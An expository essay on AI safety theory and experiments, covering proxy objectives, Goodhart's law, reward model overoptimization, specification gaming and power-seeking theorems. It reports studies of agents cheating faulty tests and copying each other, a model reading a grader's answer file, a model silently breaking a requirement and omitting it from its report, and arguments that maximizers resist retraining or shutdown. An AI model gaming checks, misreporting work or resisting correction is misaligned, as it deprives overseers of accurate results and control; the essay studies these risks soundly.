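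A collection of services may also have a single owner with a single aim. If an investment fund uses hundreds of AI services to make as much money as possible, the fund and its services together can act as a maximizer, even if none of the services has goals of its own. Drexler's narrower claim, that a group of capable AI systems isn't automatically a maximizer, seems right. His forecast that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over services has held up less well. Developers have since built agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and companies now use them in teams.

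Whether such a team serves its common interest depends partly on how its members share the benefits. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this problem in human teams, where one person may do all the work and receive only part of the gain. Malenfant (2026) tested it on AI agents in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In one version, an agent could answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a hidden danger that threatened another agent. Uncovering the danger was worth 1 to the team. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gave up 0.45 in total, so the team gained overall, but the agent gained only if it received more than 45% of the 1.

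GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private interest almost exactly, never paying when its share was slightly too small to make paying worthwhile and always paying when it was slightly more than enough. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the cases where it would lose by paying, and Fable 5 in 98%. Both had answered questions about the payoffs correctly, and their explanations sometimes put the other agent's safety first. A team of agents like Sol would miss large gains even though each member maximizes its own payoff.

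### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also influence each other without agreeing to anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

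When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In a later experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. None of the code was labeled. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

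The network figures alone don't prove that agents copied their neighbors, because Vaid didn't decide who would cheat next to whom, except for the planted agents. The experiments that changed a single line in the shared file are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat led agents to copy it. When an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Agents may have copied partly because the file made cheating seem permitted and partly because it showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not.

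The group doesn't need a goal for this to happen. Each agent had its own reason to pass the test, and saw from the file how to do it. A network with the goal of passing faulty tests would probably keep looking for ways to do so, and might work around the honest agents. Vaid didn't test for this, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem, which is some evidence against such a goal. The habit did persist in single agents that stayed in one conversation. On a new problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file.

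The experiments show that tests of single agents can badly mislead people about how a group will behave, and that the choice of members matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating, though much less once the check had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was labeled as accepted.

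### Corporations as misaligned superintelligences

In December 2017, two science fiction writers compared corporations with the kind of AI that safety researchers fear. Charles Stross's talk *Dude, you broke the future!* described corporations as very slow AIs. He argued that every company has to bring in money to survive, so companies with very different products end up pursuing the same thing. Ted Chiang's essay for BuzzFeed News discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields because its job is to pick strawberries. Chiang thought this described technology companies well, because they pursue growth and cannot step back to ask whether it is worth the consequences. He wrote that their employees can ask this, but the market doesn't reward them for it.

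The tobacco industry fits the comparison well. For decades, American cigarette companies publicly denied that smoking causes cancer, although their own scientists had evidence that it does. Pursuing sales without regard for customers' health was enough to lead to this behavior, even if nobody in those companies wanted people to get cancer.

The comparison is weaker for intelligence. Yudkowsky argues in an Arbital entry that corporations outperform individuals only at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company playing chess could do little better than let its best player choose the moves. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. A superintelligence would outperform any human at both kinds of task.

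Corporations are also imperfect maximizers, because their departments bargain, their owners disagree and laws limit them. And they depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. For example, Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, told a national television audience in 1996 what the company knew about its cigarettes.

Harm done by corporations is no reason to expect less harm from AI, though some people dismiss the worry about AI on the grounds that the real runaway maximizers are already here. Humanity has survived corporations for centuries, but that is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would not need human employees. The comparison seems sounder when used more modestly, as when Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, applies the same general tools, such as game theory, to people, corporations, states and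 AI systems without claiming that they are the same kind of thing.

The differences may also shrink. Brown & Williamson needed people like Wigand to do its research, so it could not stop him from learning what he later revealed. A company that left its research to AI agents would have fewer such people. It would depend more on whether its agents report a problem, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's tests, or copy whatever the company has already accepted.

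## What goes wrong when the maximized value leaves something out

The first argument that maximizers are dangerous is that they will give up any amount of something their value doesn't include for the smallest gain in something it does. This is the extreme form of the tobacco companies' pursuit of sales.

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor gave the example of an agent whose job is to win money on the stock market and which doesn't mind causing a crash. The example appears in the abstract of her paper on quantilizers, which are agents designed to stop short of maximizing. MIRI's *New paper* reproduces that abstract. Suppose one trading plan earns $1,000,000 and leaves the market as it was, while another earns $1,000,001 and sets off a crash that ruins millions of savers. The agent takes the second plan because it earns a dollar more and the agent's calculation doesn't include the savers'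 losses.

To protect the savers, the value has to include their savings and give those savings roughly the right weight. If the programmers charge the agent $10 for causing a crash, it will choose the harmless plan in this case, but it would still cause a crash for an extra $11.

Indifference doesn't by itself explain why the omitted things should suffer. An agent that cares nothing about forests might simply leave them alone.

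### When omitted goods compete with the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect harm. In its model, a human cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. All of them draw on a limited resource, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The human gives a robot a proxy, a measurable value that stands in for what the human cares about, but the proxy counts only some of the features. The robot then maximizes the proxy.

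If the robot ever settles on a final state, every omitted feature must be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy further by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resource for a feature that the proxy counts.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue $a$, the quality of engagement $e$, the diversity of the content $d$, and the well-being of the community $w$. Users have limited attention, which the model represents with a limit on the sum of squares:

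$$U = a + e + d + w, \qquad a^2 + e^2 + d^2 + w^2 \le 100$$

Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement alone. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and gradually trades away equal amounts of both.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
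| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy helps at first. Midway through, the true total reaches its maximum of 20. After that, each gain in revenue and engagement brings a larger loss elsewhere, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. Someone who checked the results only during the first half would conclude that the proxy worked very well.

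The loss in this table is modest because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss can exceed any limit under certain conditions. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and lowering it must keep freeing up resources for the others. Changing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This last condition holds, for example, if each further unit of a feature adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses, and both value and resource use add up across features. When all these conditions hold, the result applies whichever features the designers choose for the proxy and whatever method the robot uses to raise it.

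How well this describes a real system depends mostly on what the system can trade away. A recommender can make people's reading worse to get more clicks, but it can't clear a forest to get them. A very powerful agent could trade away nearly everything people value, because almost all of it takes some money, energy, land or attention.

The model also leaves out goods that help increase the proxy. A hospital that maximized the number of patients who survive surgery would keep its operating rooms clean, even if nobody had told it to value cleanliness. It would clean them only as much as it helped save patients, but that may be enough.

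### Too many outcomes to rule out

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers can't fix the objective of a capable enough agent by adding the missing features, because the list would be impossibly long. In their example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and scores well if there are few outages and the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

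An agent that acted at random would do little damage here, because it would rarely write a change that the utility accepted. A competent agent is more dangerous because it can find such changes. If the designers forbade it to touch the thresholds, it might find something else they hadn't thought of.

Marklund and colleagues turn this into a theorem about how much information a safe objective must contain. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers must list. They must list many because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. If describing one outcome takes terabytes and the list runs to millions, nobody can supply that much information.

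The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is far from true. Someone who knows that a blackout in Ohio is bad can infer that a blackout in Texas is bad too. A second version sorts outcomes into groups and lets the agent generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list would still be too long, but people generalize much better than this, and language models have learned a good deal of that ability from them. The theorem is a good argument against objectives that generalize badly to new situations, but it is weaker evidence that every objective must generalize badly.

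### Goodhart's law

A proxy can fail by leaving something out or by measuring the right thing with errors. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments rely on them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is more general: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Suppose a visitor wants the best meal in town and can't try every restaurant.

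- Regressional: The visitor picks the restaurant with the highest average rating. A top rating usually owes something to luck with the reviewers, so the meal will probably be a little worse than the rating suggests.
- Causal: Good restaurants often have queues. A cook who hires people to queue outside won't improve the food, because queues are a result of good cooking and not a cause of it.
- Extremal: More expensive dishes usually taste better. But the most expensive dish in town may be a steak wrapped in gold leaf, because the link between price and taste breaks down at extreme prices.
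- Adversarial: Once restaurant owners know that visitors go by ratings, some of them buy fake reviews.

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Let the proxy score be $P = V + X$, where $V$ is an option's true value and $X$ is an independent error. Suppose both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes

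$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P = p] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\,p = \frac{p}{2}$$

On average, half of any high score is true value and the other half is error. An agent that picks the option with the highest score can expect the following:

| Number of options | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
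| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The more options are searched, the further the winner falls short of its score. The shortfall is 1.1 for the winner of 10 options and 2.3 for the winner of 1,000, but the winner of 1,000 is also about twice as good. If all errors were like this, people should discount high scores, but they would have no reason to stop searching.

### Rare, very large errors

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the score is exact for all but one option in a thousand, and the errors in the faulty scores are all so large and vary so much in size that the option with the largest error always wins, whatever its true value. An option that wins this way has an average true value of 0, the same as an option picked at random.

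| Number of options | Chance that none is faulty | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0 |

Searching through 100 options gives a better result than searching through 10, but searching through 10,000 is no better than picking at random, because so wide a search lets the agent find options that exploit faults in the value it maximizes.

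Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of the true value, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

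When the errors in the agent's scores have heavy enough tails, a gigantic score is much more likely to come from a gigantic error than from a gigantic true value. As the agent demands higher scores, the average true value of what it gets therefore falls back to that of a random option. If the errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, demanding higher scores raises the average true value, and it can do so indefinitely if true value has no upper limit.

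Developers usually penalize a language model during training for moving far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before almost all the time but very occasionally give an answer that gets an extremely high score by mistake. Its average score would rise greatly and its penalty would stay small, but its answers would be no better than before. Capping the score is a simple protection because it limits how much any single error can add.

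### Pushing a reward model too far

Developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to improve the first model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when the first model is optimized too far for those scores. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized for the smaller models' scores, either with reinforcement learning or by generating up to 60,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

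The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When they kept the best of many answers, the true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the model's behavior has moved from where it started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

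Normal, independent errors can't explain the fall, because with them a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Heavy-tailed errors could, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two public reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. A more likely explanation is Goodhart's extremal mechanism, in which a reward model scores answers inaccurately when they are very different from those it was trained on. However, Kwa and colleagues tested different models from the ones Gao and colleagues used, and they think that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true value.

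More human feedback helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is a limit on how far training may move the model, equal to the square of Gao and colleagues' $d$. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. To double the best possible gain, the developers would have to make $\log M$ four times as large, which could mean going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Their formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results.

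### Specification gaming

Trained systems also exploit simpler gaps. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of surprising AI behavior, many of them examples of specification gaming. In a well-known example from 2016, researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

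A score can still leave something out when people assign it. In 2017, another team trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging its success from video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

A better search can find loopholes that earlier ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more than they had expected. But it was staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Earlier agents had never found this trick,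 and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively, with guidance from a language model.

Competence can also make a loophole less attractive. An agent playing Minecraft learned to make a crafting table appear in its inventory without building one. This earned the reward for a table, but the agent couldn't use the table to make a pickaxe. A version that had first learned from videos of the opening minutes of human games built real tables instead, which led to much larger rewards later.

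Dharna and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common such behavior is. Finding that out requires experiments that count how often it happens. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight situations in which a language model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty, and the automatic check covered only the format. The model could report the problem or invent a summary. In another, it was a sales agent $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. The only valid order was worth $30,024, so it could meet the quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belonged to a colleague. In a third, it sorted a user's email and could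 hide a message that recommended a better email assistant.

Every model Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed at least sometimes in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The rate of gaming was between 32% and 170% higher after the training. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding situations and by 43% in the others. Giving a model more time to reason raised the rate slightly. Telling a model not to use the particular trick usually lowered the rate, but in ordinary use developers seldom know every trick in advance.

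Some of this gaming may be obedience. The sales agent's instructions made the quota its top priority and told it only to "avoid" large discounts, so a model that recorded a heavily discounted sale may have been following the company's wishes as it interpreted them. When the instructions strictly ruled out invalid sales, gaming in that situation fell almost to zero.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete either honestly or by exploiting a loophole. In one task, a model had to pick out certain entries from a large log file, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by finding a file meant only for the grader and copying the answers from it. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying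 model as R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples instead of reinforcement learning. Closing the obvious loopholes removed nearly 90% of the exploits without making the models less successful at the tasks.

Thaman ran only a few dozen tasks per model, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the DeepSeek models is large and fits the results from the four pairs. Reinforcement learning seems to make specification gaming more common, but the rate of 0% suggests that a capable model need not do it often. These results don't show whether the models that do it are aiming at reward itself.

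### Understanding what people meant

The agent in Taylor's example is clever enough to crash the stock market, so it would probably understand that its owner didn't want a crash. Many people therefore find the example hard to believe, but an agent can understand a purpose without being motivated by it. People who use contraception may know why evolution favored sexual desire, but that gives them no reason to have children. Similarly, an agent that maximizes money could use its knowledge of its owner's wishes to predict when the owner will interfere.

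Current systems show some evidence of this gap. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating, and they showed they knew their behavior wasn't what users wanted.

*Why do models task game* follows one such decision step by step. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. Early on, it noted in its reasoning that the charts should stay the same, and it twice undid changes that altered them. It also noticed that nothing would check the charts automatically. After more than a hundred steps, it submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds but matched the original output in only 7.7% of cases. It reasoned that the instructions never explicitly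 required a match, and its description of the changes didn't mention the difference.

The model did this in only 2 of 77 runs, and its own reasoning may have partly led it to treat the new charts as acceptable. The case still shows that a model can write out a requirement correctly and later violate it.

The objection is partly right. If a system understands people well, its designers have a better target, because they can train it to do what people mean instead of writing out every rule. This seems to work most of the time, since even the worst model in Thaman's tests had no recorded exploit in 86% of its runs. But the designers still have to make the system pursue what people mean, and their evidence of success is itself a kind of proxy.

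### When maximizing a proxy is harmless

A proxy can leave out almost everything and still be safe if the agent can't affect what it leaves out, as with a chess program that can only make legal moves. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if their robot keeps every omitted feature unchanged, and the proxy gives the right weight to the features it includes, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to make a robot preserve a long list of things that nobody has written down.

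Limited optimization can also be safe. In the example with faulty scores, an agent that looked at 100 options did well, while an agent that looked at 10,000 did badly using the same score. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about what people want is enough for some proxy to be useful, as long as the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. But the right amount of optimization depends on the proxy's errors, and people often discover those errors only after optimizing too much.

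People can also correct the proxy as they go. In the recommender example, the designers could add diversity and well-being to the proxy once the true total stopped rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections can keep making things better, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Most known cases of specification gaming have ended when someone noticed the problem and changed the reward or the environment. This works only while people can make the change, and an agent that maximizes the old proxy has a reason to stop them, because it would produce less of what it now values under the new one.

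## Why a maximizer would seek power and resist being stopped

An agent can resist correction without fearing death or disliking people. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and its engineers want to retrain it to make staples. If it lets them, it can expect to make no more paperclips. If it resists with a 10% chance of success, it can expect to make 100 a day. A paperclip maximizer will therefore resist, as long as doing so reduces its expected production by less than 100 paperclips a day. A staple maximizer would resist being retrained to make paperclips for the same reason.

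The second argument that maximizers are dangerous generalizes from this case. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different agents would share many instrumental goals, which they pursue for the sake of other goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from modifying their utility functions, unless designers explicitly counteracted these "drives". Bostrom (2012) defined a goal as convergent if reaching it would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI systems to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom need to stop for fuel.

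Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it could use any amount of material and energy. This is dangerous because people need many of the same resources and also control the AI's off switch.

Keeping the same goal is the most disputed item on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a maximizer judges a new goal by its present one, so it will usually resist the change, as the paperclip machine does. The machine might well agree to maximize staples instead, though, if someone offered to build ten paperclip factories in return.

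### One outcome against three

Suppose the owner of a household robot wants to switch it off and leave it in the closet. If the robot prevents this, it can go to the kitchen, the garage or the garden, where it will remain. We know nothing about its goal except that it ranks these four outcomes without ties. Each outcome comes first in six of the 24 possible rankings, so if all the rankings are equally likely, there is a three in four chance that staying on is best.

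In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of counting into a theorem. Their proof swaps utilities between outcomes. In the first row below, the robot likes the closet best, and each of the other rows swaps the closet's utility with that of another place.

| | Closet (off) | Kitchen | Garage | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Shutdown |
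| Closet and kitchen swapped | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Stay on |
| Closet and garage swapped | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| Closet and garden swapped | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

Each goal that favors shutdown yields three goals that favor staying on, and no two goals that favor shutdown yield the same one. Turner and colleagues proved that if the options after one action include a relabeled copy of the options after another, at least as many versions of any goal favor the first action as the second. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that if the options after the first action include three such copies, at least three times as many versions favor the first action.

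Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost stays at the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. So for most goals, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid the ghost, even if its goal is unrelated to the usual score.

They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

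$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, and $R$ is a reward function for the agent's goal. $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent cares more about the future. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for where the agent already is, because the agent can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If we draw the reward for each of the robot's four outcomes at random between 0 and 1, the closet has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

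Even if power means being able to get what one wants, it is not true by definition that agents seek it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which one action leads to more power than another, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but is optimal only half as often. A traveler could face such a choice between a long road to three towns and a short road to only two of them. The long road keeps more options open, but only travelers who like the third town best should take it.

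### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to agents that behave optimally in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. No real system is like this, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. The theorem is also only about keeping options open. They conjecture, but do not prove, the larger claim that agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

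The assumption about goals is more questionable. "Most goals" here means most ways of assigning the same set of utilities to outcomes, with every assignment counted equally. But designers usually try to specify a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, rather than picking one at random.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a count of shuffled goals therefore reveals little about a trained agent. Someone who prefers to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values they place on those four options would rank a crime highest, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being a criminal.

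Thorstad also describes a way to give shutdown more possible outcomes than staying on. In the robot's case, the engineers could replace the closet with nine harmless dreams, such as counting sheep, and let the robot choose among them once it is off. Shutdown then leads to nine outcomes and staying on leads to three, so shutdown is best in three cases out of four. If this would work on real agents, the problem has an easy solution. But if a clever agent would see that the dreams are much the same, then counting outcomes was a poor way to predict its choice even before the dreams were added.

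The second answer seems right, and it weakens the theorem more than it weakens the original argument. People build agents to do useful things, and an agent can do most of them only while it is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. That gives a coffee-fetching robot a reason to avoid shutdown, however its designers chose its goal. But training the robot to fetch coffee might also teach it to care about what its owner wants, including her wish to switch it off. The training determines which motive is stronger, and researchers can partly test this on current models.

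### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's goals are random, and finds that even then much less follows than Bostrom thought. Bostrom reasons that agents will pursue power because it would be useful to them. But Gallow would find a billion dollars useful and still doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might not work. Likewise, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

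Gallow's random agent may care about any detail of what happens, including its own actions. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. Gallow finds that the agent becomes more predictable in three ways when it has more options or a series of choices.

A maximizer with a randomly chosen utility function is more likely to choose actions with predictable results. Suppose two actions each lead to a known outcome, and a third leads to one of two other outcomes, decided by a coin toss. If we draw the utility of every outcome from the same normal distribution, the third action is best about 30% of the time, and each of the others about 35%. The third action is best less often because its expected utility is the average of two utilities, and an average is less often extremely high. This bias doesn't clearly favor seeking power, since some ways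 of gaining power, such as inventing a new technology, have results that are hard to predict.

The agent is also more likely to keep its goals than to change them. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or accept new goals that will make it choose A. The agent may care whether its goals change, so choosing A with its old goals and choosing A with new ones are different outcomes. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore involve keeping its goals, and it will keep them two times out of three.

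Finally, a maximizer tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose a game offers ten prizes, one each day, and ends when the agent takes one. The agent will take the first day's prize only if it likes that prize best. If each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, it will wait nine times out of ten.

The household robot stays on for the same reason, but Gallow shows that this isn't a bias toward survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. Each time it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. The random agent will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. This looks absurd only because we assume that the agent minds dying, which an agent with a random goal may not. Killing all humans might leave an agent with fewer choices, because many of the decisions it faces come from other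 people.

Gallow concludes that random goals give at best weak support for the claim that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. A bias toward an action also doesn't make the action likely. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either.

The result about single choices is less damaging to Bostrom's argument than it sounds, because resources are useful mainly for later choices, which a single choice leaves out. But Gallow is right that even in a long series of choices, much depends on the downsides of getting the resources. People sometimes reply that these downsides would be small for a superintelligence. Whether something is a downside depends on what the agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about its goals.

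### Ranking options by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the idea of instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. Suppose one situation offers every lottery that another does, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation also lets the agent do better than it could in the second, whatever its goals, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

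Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing. Free information does too, because an agent can ignore it. Money and energy fit less well, since they may not help with every goal.

Most real choices give an agent some abilities and take away others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the rest then has a chance of 1/6. An agent that is easy to please gives three of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Their expected utilities are:

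| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent needs protection from one bad outcome, and the second needs help reaching one good outcome. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose if we know almost nothing about their goals.

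This problem matters less for an agent that could gain almost total power. An agent that could bring about any outcome for certain could get whatever it likes best, so no other situation could be better for it, and almost total power would be nearly as good. An agent that could gain such power would therefore be tempted to seek it, unless it already expected a very good result without it or the drawbacks of trying were too great. If there were many strong agents and none could hope to dominate the others, we might not be able to predict much about what any of them would do from the fact that power is useful.

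Gaining power doesn't always take it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as the robot and its owner do when she reaches for the switch.

### Agents that do not maximize

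Turner and Tadepalli prove that the counting argument also applies to many agents that don't maximize anything. It applies when an agent's way of choosing is "retargetable", which roughly means that whenever the agent favors shutdown, a change to its goal would make it favor staying on.

The robot's four utilities, 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The table shows how many of these assignments make each choice more likely.

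| How the robot picks an outcome | Staying on more likely | Equally likely | Shutdown more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility (a maximizer) | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowest utility | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random from those worth at least 5 (a satisficer) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| At random from the top half (a quantilizer) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| At random from all four | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shutdown | 0 | 0 | 24 |

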